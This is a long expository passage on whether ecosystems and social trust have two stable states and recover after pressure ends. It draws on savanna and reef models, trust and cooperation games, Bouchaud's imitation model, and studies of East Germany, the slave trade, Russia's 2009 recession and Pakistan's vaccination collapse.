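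In the tropics, the proposed states are open savanna and closed forest. Savanna grass burns easily, and the fires stop saplings from growing into trees. In a forest, shade suppresses the grass, so fires spread less and trees persist. In one model that Paige and colleagues describe, there is a sharp threshold at about 40 percent grass cover, above which fire can spread across the landscape and few saplings mature. Satellite images fit this account, because places with intermediate rainfall tend to have either many trees or few.

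But satellite images are snapshots of many sites, so they have the weakness described above. Critics argue that local environmental differences could produce the same two groups. Other recent work suggests that two states may be even more common than the images indicate, because forests also affect the climate around them. The fire feedback makes two states plausible, but the images alone cannot show that a particular savanna would stay savanna if conditions improved for trees.

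The argument over coral reefs is similar. In a well-known model, grazing fish help coral persist by keeping seaweed down, but a reef that loses too much coral stays covered in seaweed. Critics replied that reefs around the world had not tipped as the model predicted. Its defenders answered that the model is hard to test cleanly because reefs change slowly and storms keep disturbing them. If so, surveys mostly record reefs that are still changing.

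### Long transients

A system may also stay in one condition for decades without that condition being stable. Ecologists call this a *long transient*. For example, a modelled lake just below its recovery threshold clears slowly.

Temporary conditions can also make an ecosystem appear to have two stable states. Many shallow lakes on the Boreal Plain of western Canada switch between clear and murky, often from one year to the next, because harsh winters reset them before either condition can last. Managers drained a Hungarian lake and removed most of its fish in 1999 and 2000. By 2005–06 it was clear and full of plants, but by 2007 it was murky again. Capon and colleagues use these examples to argue that researchers often label temporary conditions as stable states.

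A transient degraded state ends by itself, whereas a stable one needs a further cut in pressure or some other intervention. Field data often cannot distinguish the two, so Paige and colleagues recommend that managers consider how an action would work in both cases. On a damaged reef, for example, they suggest rebuilding the population of grazing fish as well as planting coral. This could break the feedback if the degraded state is stable, or speed up recovery if it is transient.

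They also suggest that strictly distinguishing stable states from long transients may be holding research back, since the evidence needed to prove stability may be impossible to collect.

### What to assume about a system nobody has studied

When a system has not recovered after a pressure is removed, slow recovery is a better first guess than hysteresis, though hysteresis is a serious possibility. Most polluted lakes with long records improved, and the northern cod stock grew more than tenfold from its low point. Three of nine field experiments gave positive results, but that is a poor estimate of how common hysteresis is, because the sample is tiny and researchers tend to test systems in which they already suspect two states. With so few adequate tests, the lack of proven cases is also only weak evidence that hysteresis is rare.

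Hysteresis is more likely if a system has a strong feedback, or if it has not improved long after less damaged systems have recovered. A sudden collapse is only weak evidence of hysteresis, as the Rhône seagrass shows.

Neither guess justifies waiting for a visible threshold before reducing a pressure. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that people who wait for one may overlook "small gradual changes which sum up to a shifting baseline". His critics add that people who ignore partial evidence of a threshold may cause lasting damage while expecting the system to recover.

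## Can trust and cooperation have two stable levels?

In theory, trust and cooperation can have two stable levels. In simple models, trust settles at either a high or a low level under the same conditions, because people decide whether to trust partly by watching others. Experiments show that past experience changes how readily people trust and cooperate, but an experiment that lasts an hour or two cannot show whether a low level would persist for years.

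### How distrust sustains itself

Researchers often measure trust with a two-player game. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) used a version in which the first player gets $6 and can keep it or pass it to the second player. If the first player passes it, the money triples to $18, and the second player decides how much to return.

If the second player will return either $9 or nothing, passing earns more on average than keeping the $6 only when the chance of getting the $9 is above two thirds. If nine in ten people would return the $9, passing would earn $8.10 on average, but a player who puts the chance at 60 percent keeps the $6 every time. Someone who trusts too much soon learns from losing money, but outside the laboratory a player who trusts too little would never find out what the partner would have done, so the mistake would go uncorrected.

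Distrust can also make people less trustworthy, because cooperating benefits people only if enough others return it. *Habits of Virtue*, by Peysakhovich and Rand, reports an experiment using a repeated game with payoffs simple enough to show this exactly. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. After each round, the pair has a 7/8 chance of playing another, so a pairing lasts eight rounds on average.

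Imagine a population with only two kinds of player. Defectors never cooperate. Reciprocators cooperate at first and then copy their partner's last move. Over an average pairing they earn:

| | Partner reciprocates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 32 | 7 |
| Defector | 12 | 8 |

Reciprocating earns more than defecting if at least 1 in 20 partners reciprocate, and less if fewer than 1 in 21 do. When everyone cooperates or everyone defects, nobody gains by being the only one to change, so both states are stable.

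If pairings last n rounds on average, reciprocating is worthwhile only when the share of people who reciprocate exceeds 1/(3(n − 1)). This threshold rises as pairings shorten, from about 5 percent at eight rounds to a third at two. Suppose that a tenth of people always reciprocate and a tenth always defect, regardless of what they earn. Cooperation then survives until pairings shorten to about 1.4 rounds, but once it has collapsed, it returns only when they lengthen to about 4.3. This is hysteresis, and the pressure could be anything that shortens pairings, such as high staff turnover.

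### A model of trust

Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, adapted a model of magnets to people who choose between two options, such as trusting and not trusting. In the simplest version, with the amount of randomness in people's choices fixed at a convenient value, the level of trust m satisfies

m = tanh(Jm + F)

m is +1 if everyone trusts and −1 if nobody does. F is the outside incentive to trust, which might depend on how well courts punish fraud. J is how strongly other people's choices influence each person's. The function tanh is S-shaped and keeps m between −1 and +1.

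When half the population trusts and there is no outside incentive, a small increase in trust stops growing if J is below 1 and keeps growing if J is above 1. If ten more people begin to trust for reasons of their own and J is 0.8, their example brings in eight others, those eight bring in about six, and the increase stops at about 50 people in total. If J is 1.5, the ten bring in 15, who bring in about 22, and the numbers grow until most people trust.

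Solving the equation gives the share of people who trust as the incentive falls and then rises again:

| Incentive (F) | J = 0.8, either direction | J = 1.5, F falling | J = 1.5, F rising again |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 85% | 97% | 97% |
| +0.2 | 79% | 96% | 18% |
| +0.1 | 70% | 95% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 93% | 7% |
| −0.1 | 30% | 90% | 5% |
| −0.2 | 21% | 82% | 4% |
| −0.3 | 15% | 3% | 3% |

With J = 0.8, there is one level of trust for each F. With J = 1.5, the share of people who trust others drops from 79 percent to 4 percent when F falls to about −0.21, and trust returns only when F rises to about +0.21. A survey taken just before the collapse would still find that about four in five people trusted others.

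The same J can produce either hysteresis or irreversible loss, depending on the incentive F before the pressure began. For example, suppose two towns both have J = 1.5, and in each a badly chosen target rewards cheating and so lowers F. In the first town, F would be +0.3 without the target. Trust collapses once the target has lowered F by 0.51, and returns if the target is relaxed until it lowers F by less than 0.09. In the second town, F would be only +0.1 without the target, and trust collapses after a drop of 0.31. Scrapping the target there leaves F below the +0.21 needed for recovery, so about 90 percent of people go on distrusting unless they also gain some new reason to trust.

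The gap between the two thresholds also widens quickly as J increases, from 0.04 at J = 1.1 to 0.42 at J = 1.5 and 1.07 at J = 2.

### What the model assumes

In this version, everyone has the same inclination to trust and responds to the average of the whole population. Bouchaud also studied populations in which people differ. The more they differ, the more strongly they must influence one another to produce two stable levels of trust, so a town whose people differ may have only one stable level where a uniform town would have two.

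Whether hysteresis occurs also depends on whom people watch. Bouchaud reports that on a network that branches without closed loops, it can occur only if each person has at least four neighbours. When people respond mainly to those near them, a pocket of trust can also form and spread, so a low level of trust that would be stable in the simple model might not last. The assumption that people respond to the average is more realistic when polls or news reports tell everyone what most people think.

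Bouchaud gives no value of J for trust in a real society. J would be hard to estimate, because people who share the same information or culture may behave alike without copying each other. Even m is hard to measure. The political scientist Robert Putnam looked for behavioural measures of long-term trends in social trust and found none.

Bouchaud compared the model with data on falling birth rates and the spread of mobile phones in European countries, and on how applause dies out at concerts. The model predicts that when imitation is almost strong enough to cause a jump, the peak speed of change varies with the width of the peak to the power −2/3. Without imitation, the power would be −1. The measured values were −0.71 for births, −0.62 for phones and −0.64 for applause. These results support the idea that people imitate each other, but they are not evidence of hysteresis, because the prediction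 applies just below the strength needed for a jump, where change is fast but still reversible.

Places can also differ for a long time without having two stable levels. Voter turnout, one sign of civic capacity, has stayed high in some regions and low in others across many elections. Bouchaud attributes this to local habits, which spread slowly between nearby towns as people exchange views, and to shocks such as a factory closure, which create new differences. His equation has no collapse threshold. A town with persistently low turnout may therefore be catching up slowly or have suffered new shocks.

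People's response to a small incentive could help separate the two cases. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, points out that a small incentive can change many people's choices when the pull of others is moderate, but does little once a strong pull has trapped them. In the table above, raising F from 0 to 0.1 increases the share who trust from 50 to 70 percent when J is 0.8, but only from 7 to 10 percent in the population stuck at the low level with J = 1.5. A weak response does not prove that people are trapped, since they may not care about the incentive.

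### Trust between banks

Trust can collapse much faster in financial markets than it is likely to in a town. On 10 October 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the gap between the interest rate on loans between banks and the rate on US Treasury bills reached 4.57 percentage points, compared with a long-term average of 0.30.

*Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies* (da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet, 2014) simulates a network whose members could be banks, firms or people. A member's trustworthiness depends on its own soundness, on how trustworthy its partners are and on whether its reputation has just fallen, since a fall can set off a panic. When trust is high, members form links more readily and break them less readily.

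The researchers ran the simulation with 200 members, starting once with no links and once with nearly all possible links. For a wide range of settings, the network that started empty stayed sparse and distrustful, while the one that started nearly full stayed dense and trusting. In networks of up to about 100 members, chance alone could move the whole group from one state to the other. Such jumps were extremely rare in larger networks, so the outcome depended on the starting point. If real groups behave like this, a small association might recover its trust by luck, but a city could not count on that.

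Anand, Gai and Marsili (2009), in *Financial crises and the evaporation of trust*, also found hysteresis in a model of credit markets, where regaining trust takes considerable effort. But a loss can be temporary even when there are two stable levels. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model in which households spend more readily if total spending has recently been high. With some settings, the economy has two stable levels, and a mild downturn can cause a steep but temporary collapse of confidence.

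These results come from models. The jump in interest rates in 2008 shows that trust between banks can vanish within weeks, but it does not establish that trust has two stable levels, because a steep, reversible response would produce a similar jump.

### Habits carried from one game to the next

Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether people carry habits of cooperation into situations where cooperating no longer benefits them. They randomly assigned 96 people to spend less than 20 minutes in one of two settings. One group played the repeated game described above. The other played a version in which pairings lasted 1.14 rounds on average and exploiting a cooperator earned 6 points, so defecting always earned more. As intended, most people in the first group learned to cooperate and most in the second learned to defect.

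Both groups then played the same one-off games with anonymous partners. In one game, players could give some of their money to a person who had no say. People from the cooperative setting gave 22.7 percent of their money, and people from the uncooperative setting gave 9.5 percent. The researchers repeated this online with 237 Americans, using recipients who had not taken part in the earlier games, and the figures were 27.4 and 16.5 percent. People from the uncooperative setting were also less likely to agree that "most people can be trusted".

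The result was weaker for the decision that most directly involved trust, whether to hand money to a partner who might keep it. Players from the cooperative setting handed it over more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

In a second experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative setting spent more of their own money to punish players who had treated a third person selfishly. This suggests another feedback, in which people who are used to cooperation also enforce it.

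The design resembles tests in which ecologists start copies of a system in different states. The two groups behaved differently under the same conditions, but they made only a few decisions and did not learn the results between decisions. The experiment therefore cannot show how long the difference would have lasted. It also had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether one setting raised cooperation, the other lowered it, or both.

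Peysakhovich and Rand cite two other studies that suggest such habits fade quickly. When the rules stopped supporting cooperation, it soon fell to a very low level. Defection was the only stable outcome under the new rules. Where two outcomes are stable, Peysakhovich and Rand argue, even a short-lived habit can decide which one a group reaches. In the eight-round game, for example, a habit that raised the share of reciprocators from 3 to 10 percent would take the group past the threshold, after which reciprocating would be in players' interest even without the habit.

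### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that lost trust can take a long time to rebuild and may sometimes never return. Trust that falls faster than it recovers can still have a single stable level, so his argument does not establish that trust has hysteresis, although it is often taken to.

Suppose each broken promise lowers trust in a town council by 10 points and each kept promise raises it by 1. The council must then keep ten promises to make up for each one it breaks, so trust falls if the council breaks more than one promise in eleven and rises if it breaks fewer. This threshold is the same whether trust has been falling or rising, so recovery is slow but there is no hysteresis.

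Schweitzer and colleagues tested how trust recovers by having 262 people play seven rounds of the $6 game. The players believed they had a real partner, but the researchers had scripted the partner's choices. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Before each of the first two rounds, half the players also received a false promise that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some players received a promise of better behaviour, an apology, or both.

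Players who had received no messages passed the money just under half the time in the first two rounds. They passed it more often as the partner kept returning $9, and the fitted curve levels off at about 89 percent. For these players, selfish behaviour did no lasting damage, which counts against the strongest reading of Slovic's claim.

The false promises persuaded more people to pass the money at first, about 70 percent, but trust then recovered less. Among players who received no further messages, the fitted curve levels off at about 52 percent. A new promise before the third round immediately raised passing by 58 percentage points among players who had not been lied to, but had little immediate effect on players who had. By the sixth round, players who had never been lied to passed the money almost as often without the new promise as with it. The apology made no clear difference, though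 it offered no compensation and did not mention the lies.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception "never fully recovers", but a seven-round game is too short to support that conclusion. The long-run gap of 37 percentage points is extrapolated from the fitted curve and has a standard error of 17 points. Trust could also have been recovering too slowly for the change to show in four or five honest rounds.

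The experiment's design, however, made recovery easier than it often is in life. After every round, players learned what their partner had chosen to return, even if they had kept the money themselves. This removed the trap in which people who stop trusting gather no evidence that they were wrong. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that recovery is likely to be more limited when a betrayal ends the relationship. The players were also strangers, nearly all aged 19 to 22, and betrayal in an established relationship may do more damage.

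After a society drops a harmful performance measure, trust may be harder to restore if the measure had encouraged deception rather than just selfishness. Better care might restore patients' trust in a hospital that cut waiting times by neglecting other work. But if the hospital had falsified its waiting times, patients would also have reason to doubt the figures that showed an improvement.

### Could science reach a tipping point?

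*Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) applies the theory of regime shifts to science, where proxy optimization is already common. Universities and funders judge researchers by how much they publish, how often they are cited and the standing of their journals. Some researchers respond by splitting results into several papers or avoiding unusual questions. Output can therefore keep growing while the work gets worse. Sobkowicz treats these metrics as one of several pressures on science, along with insecure jobs, competition for grants and deliberate campaigns to discredit research.

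Researchers disagree about how much damage the metrics have done. Sobkowicz cites an effort to repeat 97 published psychology findings, which succeeded for only 36. He also cites Fanelli and Larivière, who found in 2016 that individual researchers were not publishing more after adjusting for shared authorship. They thought fears of a flood of trivial and false papers were probably exaggerated. Sobkowicz replies that even small pressures can do serious harm if they persist.

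He proposes to track the health of science along four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory capacity | breakthroughs per researcher | how far new papers change a field, range of topics |
| Verification capacity | share of output that repeats, checks or corrects earlier work | replication results, corrections and retractions |
| Trust and legitimacy | public and institutional trust, scientists' autonomy | surveys, stability of funding |
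| Human capital | whether good candidates want and can find research careers | moves from PhD to faculty posts, insecure employment |

Nobody knows what a healthy value would be for any of these, so Sobkowicz focuses on whether they are rising or falling. They also affect each other. Exploration and verification compete for the same time and money. Publicized false findings can reduce trust, and lower trust can reduce funding and make research careers less attractive.

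Sobkowicz borrows from engineering as well as ecology. In a simple model of a damaged beam, the stress on the intact part is the original stress divided by (1 − damage), so losing half the cross-section doubles the stress on the rest. The damage therefore speeds up even under a constant load. He uses ecological theory to think about recovery because an ecosystem can sometimes heal, while the beam cannot. His diagram of a collapse assumes hysteresis, but he has not yet written equations for his four dimensions, so the hysteresis remains a hypothesis.

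He also estimates that gaming of evaluations could end fast, public trust would return slowly, and lost institutional memory would not return at all. If he is right, abolishing a publication target would stop the gaming long before it repaired all the damage the gaming had done. However, he gives no measurements of recovery to support these estimates.

Ecologists look for signs that a system is nearing a threshold, such as slower recovery from small disturbances and larger fluctuations. Sobkowicz says that no such indicators exist for science and that researchers would first have to build and validate them. Even in fields with better data, these signs often give false alarms or fail to appear.

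The figures that institutions publish are a poor substitute. Funders report that nearly all the projects they pay for succeed, and researchers, universities and funders all benefit from saying so. When Sobkowicz asked funding agencies how many projects had failed, they said either that none had or that they did not provide that information. Surveys of trust can also mislead, because averages hide local distrust. In a 2019 survey, about 7 percent of people worldwide disagreed that vaccines were safe, but in France a third did.

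Sobkowicz declines to say whether science is close to a tipping point or just under strain, because the available data are too fragmentary. He suggests starting with a smaller question, such as how far people in one country still rely on one field of research when they make collective decisions.

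## Do trust and civic life come back once what damaged them has ended?

Volunteering and confidence in public institutions have often come back within a few years or decades after the cause of the damage ended. Trust in strangers has recovered more slowly, and surveys in eastern Germany show little sign of recovery after thirty years.

Cases are most useful when the cause of the damage ended on a known date, because researchers can then count the years since. Examples include the fall of a government, the end of a recession and the abolition of a trade. None of these causes was a performance measure, so these cases apply to proxies only by analogy.

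### Informers in East Germany

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, relied on citizens who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s these informers made up about one percent of the population. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990.

In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked whether people from heavily watched counties were still less trusting years later. Simply comparing counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already unusual. But each Stasi district office decided how heavily to recruit, while the districts could not make laws. The researchers therefore paired neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. They predicted each county's informer density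 from the density in the rest of its district, so that the county's own character could not drive the result.

Their data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year. They classified people by where they had lived before the Wall fell, even if they had since moved. The average county had 0.38 informers per 100 residents, with a standard deviation of 0.14. An increase of one standard deviation in informer density lowered trust in strangers by 0.098 of a standard deviation in surveys from 2003 and 2008, 13 to 18 years after reunification. That is a small effect, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The effect on political interest was larger, at 0.26 of a standard deviation, and the share of people intending to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points.

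Political interest and turnout were already lower in the more heavily watched counties in the first years after reunification. East Germans could not read their Stasi files until 1992, so the surveillance itself, rather than later revelations about who had informed, probably did much of the damage. The effect on political interest stayed fairly stable until the early 2000s and then began to shrink. The effect on turnout was also smaller in 2009 than in 1990. But more than half the original respondents had left the survey by 2005, so the later estimates are imprecise.

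The result depends heavily on the design. Across all counties, those with more informers had slightly more trusting residents. Lichter and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Stasi sent more informers to places with more trust to begin with. The relationship turns clearly negative only when the researchers compare border pairs and allow for other differences between them. Within those pairs, informer density is unrelated to turnout, unemployment or extremist voting in the 1920s and 1930s, which supports the design. Still, the estimate deserves extra caution because its sign changes between methods.

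### Volunteering recovered, but trust in strangers did not

Comparing all East Germans with all West Germans captures the effect of the whole regime, not just that of its informers. In *Does Democracy Foster Trust?*, Rainer and Siedler (2006) found that East Germans trusted other people much less than West Germans did in 1991, and that this trust had not risen significantly by 2002. But their trust in parliament and the legal system moved towards western levels between 1994 and 2002. *Germany united?*, which follows trust in institutions up to 2018, also reports that the gap between East and West narrowed.

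*The Long-Lasting Effects of Communism on Trust*, a master's thesis by Varela dos Santos (2026), uses the same panel survey as Lichter and colleagues to measure how much people trust each other. Between 2003 and 2023, people who had lived in East Germany in 1989 scored 0.30 of a standard deviation lower on an index of trust than people who had lived in the West, and the gap stayed broadly the same throughout.

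Civic behaviour has recovered much better. Vigers and Reimnitz compared Gallup polls from 2008–10 and 2022–24 in *Germany's 'Wall in the Head' Is Coming Down*. Easterners and westerners became much more alike in how often they volunteered, gave money and helped strangers, and civil society grew considerably stronger in the East. The gaps in confidence in the police, the military and the courts, which had been 11 to 13 percentage points, also narrowed. Across 53 indicators, the average gap fell from 4.9 points to 2.2. But confidence in the honesty of elections rose considerably more in the West.

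The contrast between trust and behaviour may arise partly because the studies covered different people. Gallup polled whoever lived in each region at the time, including people born after 1989 and newcomers from the West, and it counted all of Berlin as East. Varela dos Santos compared only people who were alive in 1989. An increase in volunteering could therefore come from newcomers and people born later, even if those who lived under the regime changed little.

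Rainer and Siedler offer another explanation, that distrust persisted because many East Germans suffered economic losses after reunification. If they are right, a new pressure replaced the old one, as warmer water may have replaced fishing as the pressure on cod south of Newfoundland. Current hardship is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the gap in Varela dos Santos's data remains after controlling for income, and nearly everyone in that sample had a job. A lasting effect of losing a job in the 1990s is harder to rule out.

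### Do adults change, or do new generations replace them?

The best record of how individuals changed after 1990 concerns their attitudes to the state. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did, especially those who had lived longer under communism. Wanting a larger welfare state is not a form of damage, but the panel survey is useful here because it put the same questions to many of the same people over twenty years. From the early answers, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the views of East and West would converge fully in one to two generations.

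Convergence then slowed sharply. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to hold the state responsible for people's financial security, depending on which vulnerable group the question named. On support for the sick, the gap was 11.3 points in 2002 and 9.8 in 2017. In the simple equation for slow recovery, a fixed share of the remaining gap closes each year. This gap closed by about a quarter or more from 1997 to 2002, and at that rate it would have fallen to about 5 points by 2017.

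Generational turnover explains most of the narrowing after 2002. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap on support for the unemployed fell by 6.8 points in the whole sample, but by only 0.5 points among the 2,327 people who answered in 1997, 2002 and 2017. Their answers did not converge significantly on any of the five questions after 2002. Adults seem to have adjusted somewhat in the early years and then largely stopped, although a sample of this size could miss a modest change. The stable trust gap fits this pattern, since it was measured only among people born by 1989.

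If adults do not change, recovery has to wait for people who never experienced the damage. Its speed then depends on how much of the gap children inherit from their parents. Suppose people answer surveys for 60 years of adult life and are 30 years older than their children. The share of the original gap that remains would be:

| Years since the cause ended | Children inherit none of the gap | Children inherit half | Children inherit nine tenths |
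|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 60 | 0% | 38% | 86% |
| 150 | 0% | 5% | 62% |

All three columns show slow recovery, because the gap keeps shrinking without any help. But after 30 years, the last column would be hard to distinguish from a permanent loss in a survey with an ordinary margin of error. If a large gap remains after 150 years, either parents pass almost all of it on to their children or something in the present keeps renewing it.

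German children seem to inherit part of the gap. In 2017, people born in the 1990s to at least one East German parent favoured state support more than their peers did on all five questions, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. Being born in the East made no significant difference once parentage was taken into account. Varela dos Santos also finds a gap in trust among people born after 1989 and links it mainly to their mothers. Informers had a smaller effect on people born from 1974 onwards, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

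### Formative years and surroundings

Psychologists and sociologists disagree about when experience shapes attitudes most. Some hold that people are most impressionable between 18 and 25, others that openness declines steadily from childhood, and others that people remain open to change throughout life. These theories imply very different recovery times. If attitudes set early, people who were young during a bad decade will carry its effects for another sixty years.

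Varela dos Santos tested this by calculating how much of each eight-year span of life a person had spent under the East German regime:

| Ages spent entirely under the regime | Change in trust, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10–17 | −0.21 |
| 18–25 | −0.13 |
| 26–33 | −0.01 |
| 34–41 | −0.12 |

Exposure in early adolescence has the largest estimated effect, which Varela dos Santos interprets as support for the view that openness declines with age. However, the estimate for ages 10 to 17 does not differ reliably from those for ages 18 to 25 or 34 to 41, which weakens this evidence. On a second measure, people's willingness to take risks in trusting others, only exposure at ages 10 to 17 had a clear effect.

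Distrust may also depend on where people live now. East Germans who had moved to the West scored 0.14 of a standard deviation below the West Germans around them on trust, while those who had stayed in the East scored 0.44 below the few West Germans who had moved there. Living among more trusting people may have raised the trust of those who moved West, as models in which people copy those around them would predict. But the people who left the East were better educated on average, and educated people tend to trust more, so some of them may have been more trusting before they left.

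### Lost associations and newspapers

Unlike an attitude, an association recovers only if somebody founds it again. In *The Weakness of Civil Society in Post-Communist Europe* (2003), the political scientist Marc Morjé Howard reports surveys from the mid-1990s in which people in post-communist countries belonged to an average of about 0.9 organizations each, compared with about 2.4 in older democracies. Howard argues that many people avoided joining anything after communism because their governments had pressed them to join official organizations. They also kept relying on the networks of friends that had helped them get by.

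Eastern Germany's later gains in volunteering suggest that habits of staying out of civic life can fade. But the region had unusual help, because it joined a country that already had working associations, courts and welfare agencies. Its recovery is a poor guide to how long a society would take to rebuild such institutions without help.

*The Cincinnati Post* printed its last edition on 31 December 2007. In *Do Newspapers Matter?* (2013), Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido studied the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on it most. The year after the paper closed, fewer people ran for local office there, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout fell. Turnout was still low in 2010, but the other effects had weakened.

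The *Post* never reopened, so its closure cannot show whether civic life recovers when a newspaper returns. The partial rebound shows that towns can adapt to such a loss. Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido also studied a small number of towns and elections, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

### Can distrust last for centuries?

The strongest claims of persistence concern events that nobody alive remembers. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, 2011) combined 2005 surveys of Africans with shipping records and other evidence of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group. More than a century after the transatlantic trade ended, people whose ancestors had suffered the heaviest raids trusted their relatives, neighbours and local governments less.

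Slave traders often obtained captives through kidnapping and betrayal, sometimes by people the victims knew. Nunn and Wantchekon plausibly argue that this made distrust a sensible rule, which parents could pass on to their children. But distrustful groups might also have sold more captives. To test whether raids had reduced trust, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast to predict how heavily traders had raided it.

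Between 1660 and 1788, Qing officials in China persecuted people they suspected of subversive writing. In *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, Melanie Meng Xue compared places before and after their first persecution with places that had none, and found that the number of local charities fell by about 38 percent. The same places show less trust and political participation today.

The economist Morgan Kelly raised a statistical objection to research of this kind in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places are alike in many ways, including climate, language, wealth and trust, so they do not provide independent evidence. Suppose a study compares 100 districts in ten regions, and the ten districts within each region are nearly identical. The study then has about ten independent observations instead of 100, and the usual formula understates the standard error by a factor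 of about √10, or 3.2. An effect that appears to be four times its standard error is then only about 1.3 times the correct one, and chance alone would produce an effect at least that large in about one study in five.

Kelly examined 27 published studies by replacing the historical cause with random numbers, generated so that nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, these numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real historical data did.

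Researchers have several replies. Nunn and Wantchekon had already adjusted their estimates for similarity between neighbours, although such adjustments depend on how far the researcher assumes the similarity extends. They also separated people's ancestry from where they live now, and found that most of the effect was tied to ancestry. That is harder to explain by shared local conditions, though ancestral homelands also lie near one another. Lichter and colleagues compared close neighbours, and their main results on trust held up when they allowed for influences shared within each of East Germany's 14 Stasi districts.

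Kelly's objection shows that many of these effects are less certain than researchers reported, not that they are zero. It applies most strongly to Xue's link between persecutions and trust today, and less to the drop in charities, which she measured in the same places before and after the persecutions.

Even if the long-run effects are real, they don't show which type of recovery occurred. Trust among groups raided during the slave trade may have risen a great deal since 1900 and still be lower than among other groups. In many of these places, colonial rule and weak courts followed the slave trade and gave people new reasons for distrust.

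### Russia after the 2009 recession

Russia's economy shrank by 8 percent in 2009, and the share of people who said most people can be trusted fell from 34 percent to 19 percent. Output fell by about 20 percent in the worst-hit quarter of regions but grew by 1 percent in the least affected quarter.

In *Effect of Income on Trust*, Ananyev and Guriev (2019) used the industries each region had inherited from the Soviet Union to test whether lost income had caused the loss of trust. Regions that produced oil or heavy machinery in 1989 still tended to do so twenty years later, and they lost the most income when investment and oil prices fell. Each 10 percent drop in income reduced trust by about 5 percentage points.

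Russian output had returned to its 2008 level by the end of 2011. *Crisis and Trust* (2015) reports the results of surveying the same regions again in April 2014. Trust was 1.5 points above its old level in regions where it had fallen moderately, but still 10 points below in regions where it had fallen a lot. This difference would arise if trust had two stable levels.

Slow recovery would produce a similar pattern at that date, because a deeper loss takes longer to make up. Trust fell by 15 points nationally. If it fell further in the hard-hit regions, those regions had regained at least a third of their loss by 2014. That suggests trust there was not stuck at its low point, but two surveys after the crash are too few to show whether it was still rising.

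Sorting regions by how far measured trust had fallen, as the researchers did, could also exaggerate the difference, because regional surveys contain chance errors. Suppose a region's true level of trust was 30 percent in 2008, fell to 20 percent in 2009 and was back at 30 percent by 2014. If the 2008 survey reached unusually trusting people and recorded 38 percent, the region would seem to have lost 18 points and still be 8 points short in 2014. Such regions would end up in the hard-hit group even though they had recovered fully. Sorting regions by the income loss predicted from their Soviet-era industries would avoid this problem.

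### When people remember the cause

In 2011 the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. *The Guardian* revealed the operation that July. The Pakistani Taliban, who had been campaigning against vaccines for years, used the news to accuse health workers of spying and of trying to sterilize Muslim girls.

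*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the revelation, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts with strong Islamist support relative to those with little. According to a Cato Institute summary of the study, the fall was larger for girls, and parents also became less likely to consult health workers when a child was ill. Changes in the number of vaccination drives did not differ across districts, so a loss of trust explains the fall better than a loss of services.

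A similar loss of trust followed a drug trial in Nigeria. In 1996 Pfizer tested a new drug on 200 children during an epidemic, and 11 of them died. *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'* (Archibong and Annan, 2021) found that Muslim mothers had fewer of their children vaccinated after the deaths became public in 2000.

In both countries, trust fell after the harmful act had ended, because people learned about it. People can remember an abuse long after a government stops it. Hiding an abuse may therefore delay the loss of trust without preventing it, and may give people a second reason for distrust when the truth comes out.

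Vaccination in Pakistan seems to have partly recovered. In national surveys, the share of one-year-olds with all basic vaccines rose from 54 percent in 2012–13 to 66 percent in 2017–18. These averages do not show whether the districts with the largest falls caught up, and other health programmes could have produced the rise. The Taliban also continued their campaign, so part of the pressure on trust remained. Even a full recovery in vaccination would not prove that trust had returned, since some parents may accept a vaccine from a health service they still distrust.

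### Evidence of recovery and growth

Cooperation often seems to survive war. Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and colleagues reviewed nearly twenty studies in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016). People who had experienced more violence tended to join more local groups, participate more in community life and behave more generously in experiments. The pattern appeared in surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries, in some cases years after the fighting had ended.

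The extra cooperation may be limited to people's own group. Bauer and colleagues found some signs that violence makes people more generous towards their own side in particular, which could make later conflict more likely. People can work together to repair their village's well without regaining trust in strangers. The type of harm could explain the contrast with East Germany, since an attack from outside gives neighbours a reason to rely on one another, which they lose if one of them may be an informer.

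A country's level of trust can rise far within one adult lifetime, and better institutions may help it do so. Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and Peter Thisted Dinesen report in *Danish Exceptionalism* (2014) that the share of Danes who thought most people could be trusted rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 79 percent in 2009, or about one percentage point a year. They credit better education, the arrival of more trusting generations and growing confidence in state institutions. Denmark was not recovering from a collapse, so this is not a direct test of recovery.

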